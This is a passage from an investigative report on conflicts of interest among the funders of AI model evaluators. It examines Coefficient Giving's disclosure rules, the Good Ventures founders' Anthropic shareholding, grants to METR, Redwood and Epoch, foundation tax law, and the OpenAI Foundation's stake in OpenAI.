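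Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the change: its thinking had changed about which information was important to share, and some disclosures seemed to intrude on the privacy of staff and grantees. The privacy concern is serious, since a junior grantmaker who once dated someone at a small charity should not necessarily have to disclose it publicly. It is much less persuasive for senior people and large grants. The household tie at OpenAI is public knowledge because Open Philanthropy published it before the change. If the grant had come in the autumn, the ties might have stayed internal.

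Internal disclosure can still work well for the donors. If Moskovitz and Tuna know that an investigator is friends with a grantee, they can discount the investigator's advice. Someone reading an evaluator's report can't do this because they don't see the disclosure, yet they are the one who needs to know whether the funding came through a friend of the lab.

### Coefficient Giving's current rules

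Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is a public summary of a longer internal document. Each grant investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and updates it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports the investigator financially. The legal team reviews the list, consults the organisation's leaders and recommends what to do.

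The mildest remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it to the other people who must approve the grant. A stronger one is to have an independent reviewer evaluate the grant, and the strongest is recusal. The choice depends on how strong the conflict is, how biased the decision might be or look, and whether another suitable reviewer is available. At the start of every investigation or renewal, the investigator must make sure their manager and any other approvers know about the conflict.

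Other rules bar all staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list and from trading on important information that is not public. Staff must also disclose gifts worth more than $50 that they cannot politely refuse. Coefficient Giving discourages them from joining the boards of grantees or possible grantees, and suggests that they attend as observers instead. That advice is missing from a longer summary that Open Philanthropy had online in 2025, so it may be new. It would have applied to Cotra's seat on Redwood's board.

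These are sensible rules, but they fit some of the ties above better than others.

The yearly lists are for investigators, so a chief executive with a conflict would presumably fall under the general instruction to bring any other conflict to the legal team. But the legal team consults leadership about remedies, and lawyers may find it awkward to tell the chief executive to stay out of a decision. Karnofsky was running the organisation when he had a conflict in 2017.

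The rule on shares restricts trading, so an employee who bought shares in a lab before it went on the list could apparently keep them but would be unable to sell. An investigator with such a holding would have to disclose it if it overlapped with their grants. Coefficient Giving has not published the list.

A third difficulty is specific to funding evaluators. The 2025 summary's examples of conflicts include a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. If the spouse is instead an executive at Anthropic, and the grantee tests Anthropic's models, the spouse gets nothing from the grantee, but the grantee's findings could hurt the spouse's company. An investigator might well list this under "any other interests", and a careful lawyer would probably act on it. But someone following the named categories could miss it, because those categories were written with charities in mind, and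 most charities do not audit the companies where staff members' spouses work.

Finally, the rules apply to Coefficient Giving's staff. The public summary does not cover what Good Ventures' founders own, or what happens when a grant might affect the value of their holdings. An investigator with $10,000 of Anthropic stock would have to report it for any grant it might bias, while the main donors could own far more without these rules requiring anyone to step aside. This makes some sense because staff policies are usually meant to protect donors from employees who misuse their money, but it does not protect the public from the donors' own interests.

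### The case for keeping acquaintances involved

Open Philanthropy defended its approach by arguing that ruling out grants with a personal connection would mean passing over some of its best chances to do good. The Long-Term Future Fund, the smaller grantmaker that once applied for Tallinn's money, worked through the same problem in more detail. In *Request for Feedback*, one of its members published a draft policy and argued about it with readers.

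Under the draft, a fund member would have to step aside if the applicant was a close relative, a current romantic partner, or a partner from the past year. For weaker ties, such as housemates and former partners from longer ago, the member could still vote, but the fund would publish the connection if it made the grant. Friendships would need disclosure only if the friends spent about four hours a month together in close company.

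These draft rules are clearer than Coefficient Giving's, where the remedy depends on a lawyer's judgement. They are also less strict than they first appear, because a member whose partner merely worked for the organisation seeking money was required to disclose the relationship but not to recuse themselves. Recusals would generally stay private, so outsiders would learn about moderate conflicts but not severe ones.

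Some readers thought this far too lax. One wanted recusal for close friends and active collaborators, and disclosure for all personal friends. Another said that Open Philanthropy's silence about relationships had made them trust its grants less.

The drafter replied that usually only one or two fund members knew enough to judge a project, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. If they stepped aside, the fund might turn down a good project that nobody else understood, or the remaining members would take the recused member's word for it. In the second case, the recused member would still be deciding, only less visibly. Strict recusal would also penalize grantmakers for getting to know the people they fund.

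I find the second half of that argument stronger. Recusal achieves little if everyone else votes as the absent member would have. But as one reader pointed out, a recused member can still share what they know, and the others can check it and decide. The drafter thought that part-time volunteers, who could spend about an hour together on a grant, did not have time for this. Coefficient Giving has full-time staff and makes grants of many millions of dollars, so it can afford an independent reviewer.

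The argument doesn't count against disclosure either. The drafter resisted recusal but wanted to publish more than Open Philanthropy did, so that donors could see the connections and complain about bad grants. A funder worried about privacy could publish the type of tie without the name. For example, it could disclose that someone who approved a grant to an evaluator has a close relative at a lab that the evaluator tests.

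The shortage of informed people was most severe when the field was new. Around 2020, perhaps only a handful of people could judge a proposal to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and most of them knew each other. METR now lists more than 20 technical staff, and governments have their own testing bodies. Finding a competent reviewer who has never lived or worked with the applicant is still hard for a strange new research idea, but it should be fairly easy for a renewal grant to an established evaluator.

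## The Good Ventures founders' Anthropic shares and their grants to evaluators

Coefficient Giving's conflict rules do not cover its main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna. In early 2025 the couple reportedly moved Anthropic shares worth about $500 million to a nonprofit vehicle. If they kept none, a fall in Anthropic's value would reduce their charitable budget but not their own wealth. The shares have since risen greatly in value. Over the same period, the couple's money has funded a good deal of the outside testing of AI models.

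### The 2021 investment

Anthropic announced its Series A, its first big sale of shares to investors, in May 2021. Tallinn led the $124 million round. Anthropic also listed Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit funder, as investors. The announcement gave only the total, not how much Moskovitz paid or what fraction of the company he got. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* calls him a major investor in the round.

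This was an unusual group of backers for a technology start-up. Anthropic's founders seem to have wanted early investors who cared about the company's mission, and to have worried that venture capital firms would push it towards profit. Venture capitalists were already interested in AI, so Anthropic could probably have raised the money without Moskovitz, though perhaps on terms its founders would have liked less.

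Moskovitz made no statement in the announcement, and it is hard to infer his motives from the purchase alone. He had funded research on AI risk for years, so he may have wanted a safety-minded lab to exist and to have patient owners. He may also have thought Anthropic was a good investment, which it turned out to be. He could easily have had both motives. Tallinn, who also gave to AI safety, has described a similar mix of caution about AI and willingness to invest in it.

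From 2021, Open Philanthropy was tied to Anthropic by Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei and by its main donor's shares in the company. A staff conflict policy could address only the marriage. There is no evidence that the marriage led to the investment.

### What the shares are worth

"Nonprofit vehicle" could mean Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, a donor-advised fund or some other tax-exempt body. If it is a charity, they can't take the money back, so they no longer stand to profit personally from those shares. They would normally still have a say in where the money goes.

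The $500 million is a value, not a number of shares, so the simplest way to update it is to assume that the holding grew at the same rate as Anthropic's valuation. Kahn puts that valuation at about $60 billion in January 2025, which would make the holding about 0.8% of the company. The table applies that percentage to later valuations. The February 2026 valuation comes from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the May one from Kahn, and the November one from Huamani (2026), *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

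| Date | Value of Anthropic | Value of a 0.83% holding |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $60 billion | $0.5 billion |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $3.2 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $8.0 billion |
| 19 November 2026, after the first day of public trading | $1.75 trillion | $14.6 billion |

(For the last date, Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, gives a value of $1.27 trillion. That is hard to square with Cameron's own share prices, which fell by only 13% between the opening and the close on a day when the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion.)

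The later values of the holding are probably too high. Anthropic issued new shares each time it raised money, which reduced every existing owner's percentage. The vehicle may also have sold some of its shares. If the $500 million figure was based on a later, higher valuation of Anthropic than the January one, the holding was a smaller part of the company from the start, and every row should be lower.

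In September 2026 a critic who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026) put the holding at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. Sixteen months from early 2025 is roughly May 2026, for which the table gives $8.0 billion. The critic's figure is therefore about what the holding would be worth if the vehicle had sold nothing. It is a reasonable estimate, but it may well come from the same kind of scaling, which would not account for any shares sold.

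Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing provides little information about this holding. Such filings list the directors, the top executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of shares, and this holding was probably below 1%. The listing could lead to more disclosure later, because large investment managers must report their holdings of listed shares to the SEC every quarter. If such a manager held these shares at the end of December 2026, they should appear in a report due in February 2027.

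### Do they make up most of the foundation's portfolio?

kevinnbass makes two further claims: that Moskovitz put the shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, and that they are now the majority of its portfolio. American private foundations file a yearly tax return, Form 990-PF, which anyone can read. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* gathers the main figures from the foundation's returns up to the year ending June 2024, when its total assets were $7.94 billion. The transfer happened after that, so none of these returns can confirm it.

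These figures allow a rough test of the word "majority". If the shares went to the foundation and its other assets stayed at $7.94 billion, the foundation would have had $15.6 billion in September 2026. The $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares would have been 49% of that, just under a majority.

That share is close enough to half that whether it passed half depends on what happened to the foundation's other assets. In the year to June 2024, the foundation's total assets grew by about $2.1 billion. Another year of similar growth would have lowered the Anthropic share to about 43%, while large grants or a fall in its other investments would have pushed it above half. If the $14.6 billion estimate for November is right, the share had reached about 65% by then, so the claim is more likely to be true now than when the critic made it.

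All of this assumes that the foundation has the shares, and there are reasons to doubt it. Moskovitz and Tuna give a lot of money by other routes. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reports that the couple had donated more than $4 billion by November 2025, including more than $600 million that year. The foundation's tax returns show a total of only about $1.6 billion in charitable payments by June 2024. Giving after that date accounts for some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

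MATS's *Financial Transparency*, which lists donations to a programme that trains AI safety researchers, also suggests that the shares may be in a donor-advised fund. In 2025 MATS received about $20 million from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving combined, but only $4.6 million of it came from the Good Ventures Foundation. The other $15.5 million came through National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation, both of which run donor-advised funds. Some of that may be other donors' money, since Coefficient Giving now works with several. US tax law also encourages giving shares this way, because someone who gives unlisted shares to a donor-advised fund can usually deduct their full market value, while giving them to a private foundation usually earns a much smaller deduction.

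The foundation's return for the year to June 2025, due by May 2026 at the latest, would show whether it received the shares. Private foundations, unlike most charities, must publicly disclose who gave them large gifts and describe any that were not cash. If the return records a gift of Anthropic shares, kevinnbass's claim about the foundation's portfolio is right. If it doesn't, the claim is wrong, and the shares are probably held somewhere that doesn't publish a list of its investments.

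kevinnbass's larger argument is that METR can't risk harming Anthropic, since the company's collapse would bring down many of METR's funders too. This is hard to believe of Good Ventures, given its tax figures. Even without any Anthropic shares, the foundation's assets in June 2024 would have covered about 21 years of charitable payments at that year's level of $377 million.

But the couple's giving has grown since then. Coefficient Giving expects to give away $2 billion in 2026. If Good Ventures had to pay for all of that, $7.94 billion would last about four years at the same rate. A collapse of Anthropic would not bankrupt the funder, but it might well force the funder to give less. An evaluator that depends on Coefficient Giving would have some reason to worry about that if it knew how much of the budget depended on Anthropic.

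Anthropic doesn't pay for these grants, so the critic is wrong to say the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll". The vehicle would have to sell shares to another investor and give away the cash, and Anthropic's managers have no say in where the cash goes. However, the donor's capacity to give does rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

### The grants to evaluators

Moskovitz also sat on the board of the grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz*. Tuna is president of Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for some of the grants, and Moskovitz is its secretary and treasurer. Neither takes a salary. Grant investigators choose the individual evaluators, and the couple may see little of that work. But no one at Coefficient Giving could insist that its main donors recuse themselves, the way a manager can with an employee.

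The largest recent grant of this kind was $36 million to Redwood Research in November 2025, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Grantexec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of tax data, lists two older grants to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that builds widely used tests of AI models. The table shows these grants and a selection of others for testing models or building tests. The amounts come from several sources because funders and recipients publish separately.

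| Recipient | When | Amount | Purpose or route | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Probably the year to June 2023 | $5.16 million and $4.03 million | General support | Grantexec |
| Researchers building tests for AI agents | From 2023 | $25 million programme | Benchmarks | Schmidt Sciences |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | $4.13 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Epoch AI | April 2025 | $8.5 million | From Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI |
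| Redwood Research | November 2025 | $36 million | From Coefficient Giving | Smith |
| Apollo Research | 2026 | $306,000 | From Moskovitz, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | $22.7 million | From Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI |

The two figures for Epoch AI in 2025 don't match. The larger may include the smaller, or they may be separate awards, so adding them could count the same money twice. Redwood and Epoch received $67.2 million between April 2025 and October 2026, counting only the larger Epoch figure.

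The $67.2 million in grants is a lot of money for the recipients but very little compared with the shares. If the holding is worth $14.6 billion, half of 1% of it would cover all the grants. A critical report that lowered Anthropic's price by 1% would cost the vehicle $146 million, about twice as much as the grants. Donors who cared only about their investment would therefore have a reason to avoid upsetting the market, though such donors would be unlikely to have funded the tests at all, and one evaluation will rarely move the price of a company this size by 1%.

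Moving the shares to a nonprofit also changes the conflict of interest without fully removing it. Moskovitz and Tuna fund malaria prevention and many other causes besides AI safety. A donor who would never soften a safety finding for personal gain might be tempted to if a fall in the share price meant less money for bed nets. There is no evidence that either of them has reasoned this way.

Losing these grants would affect the evaluators in the table differently. Apollo's $306,000 is small, and Apollo also earns fees from clients, so the loss would probably not hurt it much. Redwood would find it far harder to replace $36 million, because it seems to have few other potential funders. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that safety infrastructure of Redwood's kind "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and Coefficient Giving has acknowledged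 that it provides a large share of the philanthropic money for AI safety.

The conflict of interest could also encourage harsh reviews of Anthropic's rivals. After a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. OpenAI is Anthropic's closest rival, so a funder that wanted Anthropic's shares to rise would have liked a harsh report on OpenAI at least as much as a gentle one on Anthropic. Anyone who checked only reviews of Claude for bias could miss this.

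Donors can also shape evaluation through the groups they don't fund. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Transformer reported that she has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A pause would certainly be bad for the value of the shares. But Open Philanthropy was choosing research over protest campaigns before Anthropic existed, and a funder can turn down a campaign group for many ordinary reasons, such as doubting that its tactics work. Elmore's charge would be more convincing if Coefficient Giving had also rejected technically strong evaluators that were hostile to Anthropic. No such case is publicly known, though rejected applicants have little reason to publicise their rejections.

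### The RAND grant and METR

METR has no row in the table because it doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its donors, but Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, which housed METR's team until late 2023. Later, money that Open Philanthropy gave to a programme at RAND reportedly led to $10 million for METR.

If so, this was a pass-through grant, and a big one for METR. The $10 million is about a seventh of the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August 2026, even though METR had many more donors by then. It is unclear whether the $10 million was part of METR's $17 million share of its 2024 project with RAND or was in addition to it.

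How much the grant matters depends mostly on who picked METR.

Open Philanthropy could have given RAND the money on the understanding that RAND would pass it to METR, which would in effect have made it an Open Philanthropy grant to METR. Alternatively, RAND could have run its own selection and chosen METR on the merits. Open Philanthropy would then have had much less influence, although people at RAND might still have guessed what their funder would like. It seems at least as likely as either of these that Open Philanthropy paid for a programme on testing AI models without naming a recipient, while knowing that only a few organisations could do the work and that METR was the best known of them.

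The funder's records aren't enough to distinguish these cases. Open Philanthropy published a list of its grants with the recipient, amount, date and subject, but it doesn't show where the money went after the first recipient. The tax data has the same limitation. For example, Grantexec shows $10.5 million from the Good Ventures Foundation to RAND for general support, apparently in the year to June 2023.

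The similar amounts are only weak evidence that this general support grant to RAND was the source of METR's $10 million. Recipients can normally decide how to spend general support. METR also didn't become an independent organisation until December 2023, so RAND would have had to hold the money for some months or pay it to the Alignment Research Center. If the grant was the source, the label "general support" would suggest that RAND chose to fund METR.

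RAND was also linked to Anthropic, because its chief executive, Matheny, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Routing money through RAND therefore gave the decision to an institution connected to the lab. But RAND had a wider range of funders and, since the trustees owned no shares, less to gain from Anthropic's success. There is no sign that Matheny picked METR himself.

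The grant's terms also matter. A donor who pays a grant in full and never hears from the recipient again has very little influence over it. The donor has more influence if it pays in instalments that depend on progress reports, or if the recipient hopes for a renewal. With a pass-through grant, it also matters who reads those reports. If METR answered only to RAND, Open Philanthropy would have had no easy way to show displeasure. Readers could answer these questions from the agreements between Open Philanthropy and RAND and between RAND and METR, and the three organisations could easily publish the relevant clauses.

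The grant supports kevinnbass's argument only in part. It shows that METR has received money from this source, but not that METR depends on Good Ventures. The $10 million is a small part of METR's known funding, and any other contributions from the couple would have to come through pooled funds that METR hasn't broken down by donor.

### What the donors and Coefficient Giving have said

In the interview, Smith mentioned to Berger an impression that Coefficient Giving is the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and added that Coefficient Giving did not have "the same personal stakes" as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He said Coefficient Giving's work overlaps a good deal with that of the OpenAI Foundation, which had hired away one of his colleagues.

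This is a fair description of Berger's own position, as far as anyone can tell. It is also true of Moskovitz and Tuna in a narrow sense if they gave away all their Anthropic shares. But an institution can have a stake in a company even when nobody who works there does, and Berger didn't discuss the shares. Smith had asked about the hostility between the two companies' chief executives.

Berger's general case for philanthropic funding is stronger. He said that governments have set up testing institutes but struggled to keep their staff, and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. If he is right, refusing money from Good Ventures would often mean that a test isn't done or that the lab pays for it. A lab's fee is a more direct conflict than a grant from a donor with a stake of less than 1%. This justifies taking the money, but it is not a reason for the donors to keep the size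 of the holding private. Publishing it would let readers of an evaluation judge the conflict for themselves.

Coefficient Giving has also stressed that it is becoming less dependent on one couple. It told Transformer, a news outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, that it was increasingly working with other donors and had raised more than $300 million from them in the last few years. That money was for global health and wellbeing, however, so it does not diversify the funding of AI evaluators. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving had publicly urged other donors to enter AI safety, correct its blind spots and make new bets. New donors could reduce the problem considerably, unless their money also comes from Anthropic shares. Some of it may, because Anthropic's founders and staff now have a great deal to give.

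Moskovitz and Tuna were early signers of the Giving Pledge, in which rich people promise to give most of their wealth to charity. The pledge doesn't limit whom they can fund, so the proceeds from their Anthropic shares could go to a group that tests Claude. Neither Berger's interview nor the statement to Transformer includes a promise to sell the shares by a certain date or to withhold the proceeds from evaluators.

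A promise to pay evaluators only from Good Ventures' other investments would do less than it seems to. Even if the Anthropic money went to malaria nets instead, the total budget would shrink when Anthropic's share price fell, and evaluators might still lose funding. Selling the shares would be more effective, and it became much easier once Anthropic listed in November 2026. The donors might reasonably object that an early sale would have cost their causes billions of dollars. If the vehicle had sold everything in February 2026, it would have received about $3.2 billion for shares that might have been worth four times as much by late November.

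Anthropic's February 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company, according to Transformer. An evaluator that depends on grants from an Anthropic shareholder would apparently meet this requirement, because it owns no shares itself.

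## Foundations that hold shares in the companies their grants are meant to check

Other funders faced this problem before Good Ventures did. A foundation with an endowment invests its money for the best return and gives some of it away, and different people usually do the two jobs. If nobody compares their work, the foundation can profit from what its grants are meant to prevent. For example, a health foundation that owned tobacco shares would profit from cigarette sales to the smokers its clinics treated.

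Critics of foundations have mostly complained that such investments undo the good the grants do. With AI evaluators, the worry is that a grantee will hesitate to publish something that would lower the value of its funder's investments. The best-known case mainly concerns the first complaint, but part of it closely resembles the evaluators' situation.

### The Gates Foundation in 2007

In January 2007 the Los Angeles Times published a two-part investigation of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. *Dark cloud over good works of Gates Foundation* (Piller, Sanders and Dixon, 2007) began with a 14-month-old boy in Ebocha, Nigeria, who had been immunised against polio and measles in a vaccination drive the foundation supported. He had struggled to breathe almost since birth, which people there blamed on fumes from the flares at a nearby oil plant. The foundation had put $218 million into polio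 and measles work worldwide. It had also invested $423 million in the five oil companies responsible for most of the flares in the Niger delta, according to a passage reprinted in Boing Boing's *Gates Fndtn. invests in firms that harm those it seeks to aid* (2007).

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Investments Often Don't Jibe With Philanthropic Priorities* (2007) reported that the newspaper found the Gates Foundation had at least $8.7 billion in companies that undercut its work or behaved irresponsibly in other ways. That was about 41% of the investments the reporters examined, excluding government bonds and loaned investments, according to a summary by the journalists' association IRE (2007). The reporters counted only companies that professional rating services placed among the worst.

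Some of the figures are weaker evidence than they look. *Money clashes with mission*, the second part of the Los Angeles Times series, puts the foundation's stake in sub-prime mortgage lending at more than $2.2 billion. Nearly $1.9 billion of that was in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two federally chartered companies that bought mortgages of all kinds. Only $367 million was in the sub-prime lenders themselves.

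The second part also contains the closest parallel to an AI evaluator. Solid Ground, a nonprofit in Seattle, counselled victims of predatory lenders and had received $1.2 million from the Gates Foundation since 1998. The foundation also held more than $2 million in securities from one such lender, Ameriquest. A couple who said Ameriquest had tricked them into a ruinous loan found a lawyer through Solid Ground and sued. The foundation's investment in Ameriquest evidently did not stop Solid Ground from helping people act against the company.

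This is only mildly reassuring, because the holdings were a small part of the foundation's $35 billion endowment. The Ameriquest securities made up less than 0.01% of it, and probably nobody at Solid Ground knew about them. The holdings in the five oil companies made up about 1.2%. A foundation with half its money in one company would notice if that company got into trouble, and its grantees would have more reason to care.

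### The foundation's reply

The Gates Foundation at first said it would review its investments, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Reviews Investments* (2007). In a statement dated 11 January, four days after the first article, it said it did not expect to change its approach. Alliance magazine reported the reversal under the headline *Turn and turn about from Gates Foundation on investments*.

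The Gates Foundation's *Our Investments* (2007) argued that judging companies would take staff away from grants and into subjects they did not understand. It said it was unclear where to draw the line, for instance if 1% of a company's output went into cigarette packaging. It added that a company would often not notice if the foundation sold its small stake to someone else. It also rejected the suggestion that the foundation was secretive, since its tax forms listed every investment and were on its website.

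It kept two exclusions. It would not own shares in companies whose profits depended on activity that Bill and Melinda Gates found egregious, which in practice meant tobacco. It also would not own shares that created a conflict of interest for either of them.

So the investigation changed little at first. The foundation had already split in two in 2006, before the articles appeared, with one body to hold the endowment and another to run the programmes. Bill and Melinda Gates were trustees of the foundation and also oversaw its investments.

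The reply is reasonable for a foundation with thousands of small holdings in industries it knows little about. It works less well for an AI safety funder that owns a large stake in an AI lab, because that funder has only one company to consider and already employs people who study the company's conduct. Whether the lab would notice a sale also matters little, because the purpose of selling would be to free the evaluator's funder from a conflict of interest, not to punish the lab.

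Some overlap is nearly unavoidable. A foundation that invests in the whole stock market owns part of Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind. It also has an indirect interest in Anthropic, since *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Google's stake in the company at 13.4%. And it owns part of Microsoft, which received 27% of OpenAI in the October 2025 restructuring (Fortune, 2025). Barring evaluators from taking money from any foundation with an interest in a lab would exclude almost every large foundation, including several with no other connection to the AI industry. Limiting how much of a foundation's endowment can be in one lab would be more practical.

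### What American law requires

The US tax code has special rules for private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company. Congress wrote most of these rules in 1969, when it worried that rich families were using foundations to avoid tax and keep control of their businesses. Four of them seem as if they might apply here.

Section 4942 requires a foundation to calculate the average value of its investments each year and spend about 5% of that on charitable purposes by the end of the following year. If it spends less, it owes a 30% tax on the shortfall. A grant to a nonprofit evaluator counts towards the 5%, whoever the evaluator tests. The rule covers only how much the foundation gives, not whether a grant conflicts with an investment.

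Section 4943 limits excess business holdings. A foundation and its insiders (its managers, its large donors and their families) may together normally own no more than 20% of a company's voting shares, or 35% if unrelated people control the company. A foundation that owns 2% or less complies whatever its insiders own. If a gift puts a foundation over the limit, it generally has five years to get rid of the excess.

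A foundation that funds evaluators has a conflict of interest when much of its money is in the company they evaluate, but this rule measures only how much of the company the foundation owns. At Anthropic's value of $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, a $7 billion holding would be 0.4% of the company, far below any limit, and could still be most of the foundation's money.

Section 4941 forbids self-dealing, which covers most transactions between a foundation and its insiders. The foundation can't lend them money, buy property from them or let them use its assets, even on fair terms. An independent evaluator is not an insider, and neither is a lab unless insiders own more than 35% of it. If a donor personally owned shares in a lab and the foundation paid for a test that made the lab look safe, the donor might gain. But Treasury regulations allow benefits that are only "incidental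 or tenuous", and a small rise in a share price would probably qualify. A grant made to raise the value of the donor's own shares would be much harder to defend, though it would also be much harder to prove that this was its purpose.

Under section 4944, a foundation must not make investments so imprudent that they endanger its charitable work. Putting half the endowment into one technology company doesn't necessarily break this rule, because the test is whether the managers took ordinary business care when they made the investment. The rule also doesn't apply to shares that a donor bought and then gave to the foundation. State laws on prudent investment usually require charities to diversify, with exceptions for special circumstances. A state attorney general could use these laws to object that a foundation was risking too much money on one lab, but the foundation could respond without addressing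 its relationship with the evaluators it funds.

Donor-advised funds face even fewer limits. The cap on business holdings applies to them, but the 5% minimum does not.

### An illustration with round numbers

Suppose a private foundation has $12 billion, including $7 billion in shares of one lab, and the lab's share price falls by 20% and stays there. The foundation is hypothetical, but its proportions are not far from those estimated for Good Ventures, if Good Ventures holds its founders' Anthropic shares.

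| | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the lab | $7.0 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Other investments | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Total | $12.0 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Minimum payout a year, at 5% | $600 million | $530 million |

The foundation has lost $1.4 billion, and the amount it must give away each year has dropped by $70 million. That drop is about as large as all the commitments METR announced in August 2026, nearly twice Redwood Research's $36 million grant, and about 90 times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grant of $775,000 to METR.

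The danger to any one evaluator is smaller than these comparisons make it look, because the foundation would spread the loss over everything it funds. If it gave exactly the 5% minimum and cut every grant by the same proportion, each would shrink by about 12%. An evaluator receiving $5 million a year would lose roughly $580,000, which would hurt but not close the organisation. The cut would also come slowly, because the payout depends on average values over a year. A foundation that already gave more than 5% would not have to cut anything.

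The people who run the foundation would feel more pressure, since they would see the whole $70 million a year disappear. If they thought an evaluator's report had caused it, they might wonder whether a $5 million grant was worth the loss. Few reports could cut a lab's value by 20%, but one that led a government to block the lab's next model might.

Funders whose wealth comes from shares in AI companies can pay for more testing of those companies when share prices rise, and the AI safety field may be counting on such a rise. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of safety money depended on two AI companies' stock-market listings.

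### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has a far larger stake than the invented foundation and also controls the lab. It received about 26% of the company in the October 2025 restructuring. Its interest was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Of this, $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

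The OpenAI Foundation's budget depends on OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the nonprofit's stake will be worth, and that the nonprofit will spend this wealth on philanthropy. The foundation also gets more shares if OpenAI reaches a certain valuation.

The OpenAI Foundation intends some of its money for people who check AI models. In early 2026, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including early spending from a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience". The resilience programme covers children's safety, biological threats and the safety of AI models, and its work on model safety includes support for "independent testing and evaluations". Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, heads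 the programme.

By early December the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Most of the recipients it has announced work outside AI safety. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. In October 2026 it announced $50 million for 163 community groups, arts organisations and local news outlets, listed in its *Supporting Communities* (2026). None of these announcements describes a grant to an evaluator of frontier models, so the conflict of interest is mostly a potential one.

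The OpenAI Foundation would have a serious conflict of interest if it paid an evaluator to test OpenAI's models. A 1% fall in the value of its stake would cost it $1.67 billion, more than everything it committed in those eight months. A 20% fall would cost it $33 billion, more than the whole $25 billion commitment. The evaluator would be working for the lab's controlling owner, and a co-founder of the lab would be in charge of the programme that paid it. Under the audit standard on obligations to a client's owners, a grant from the OpenAI Foundation is much closer to a payment from OpenAI than to a grant from someone who owns less than 1% of Anthropic.

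The four tax rules don't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is not legally a private foundation. If it were, it would have to give away roughly $8 billion a year on assets of $167 billion. If its shares carry votes, it would probably also have to sell part of its 26% stake, which is above the usual limit. Public charities are exempt because they normally depend on many donors or do charitable work directly, which is supposed to keep them accountable. That reasoning doesn't fit well with a charity whose wealth comes almost entirely from one company.

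Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition that monitors OpenAI, put this criticism more sharply. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quoted him asking whether OpenAI's foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

But the OpenAI Foundation's control of the company gives it good reason to want honest tests. If it learns that a model is dangerous, it can order changes, whereas a small shareholder can do little except complain or sell. It also has more to lose than anyone else from a disaster that nobody saw coming. It has much less reason to want the public to read the results, so an evaluator that took its money would need a firm right to publish them.

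### Charities that gave Dario Amodei their votes

Charitable shareholders can also be tied to a lab through their voting rights. The 33 exhibits to Anthropic's October 2026 filing include two irrevocable proxies that give Dario Amodei the votes of two charities that own Anthropic shares, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A proxy is permission to vote someone else's shares, and the owner can't withdraw an irrevocable one while it is in force. The charities still own the shares, so they gain or lose money as the price changes. Both proxies are public, so readers can check them for the charities' names and any limits on how Amodei may vote.

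His votes probably give him little influence now. Anthropic explained in the filing that a company owned by its seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, and all the ordinary shares divide the other 49.9%. As Zinner points out, the general vote elects only three of the seven directors, and the founders' share can decide those three seats even if every ordinary share votes the other way.

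The proxies could matter more in unusual circumstances, such as a separate vote of the ordinary shareholders or a split among the founders. They could also matter after the founders' control ends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the Long-Term Benefit Trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders leave. The votes may have mattered more when the charities signed them away, if that was before the founders had their special share.

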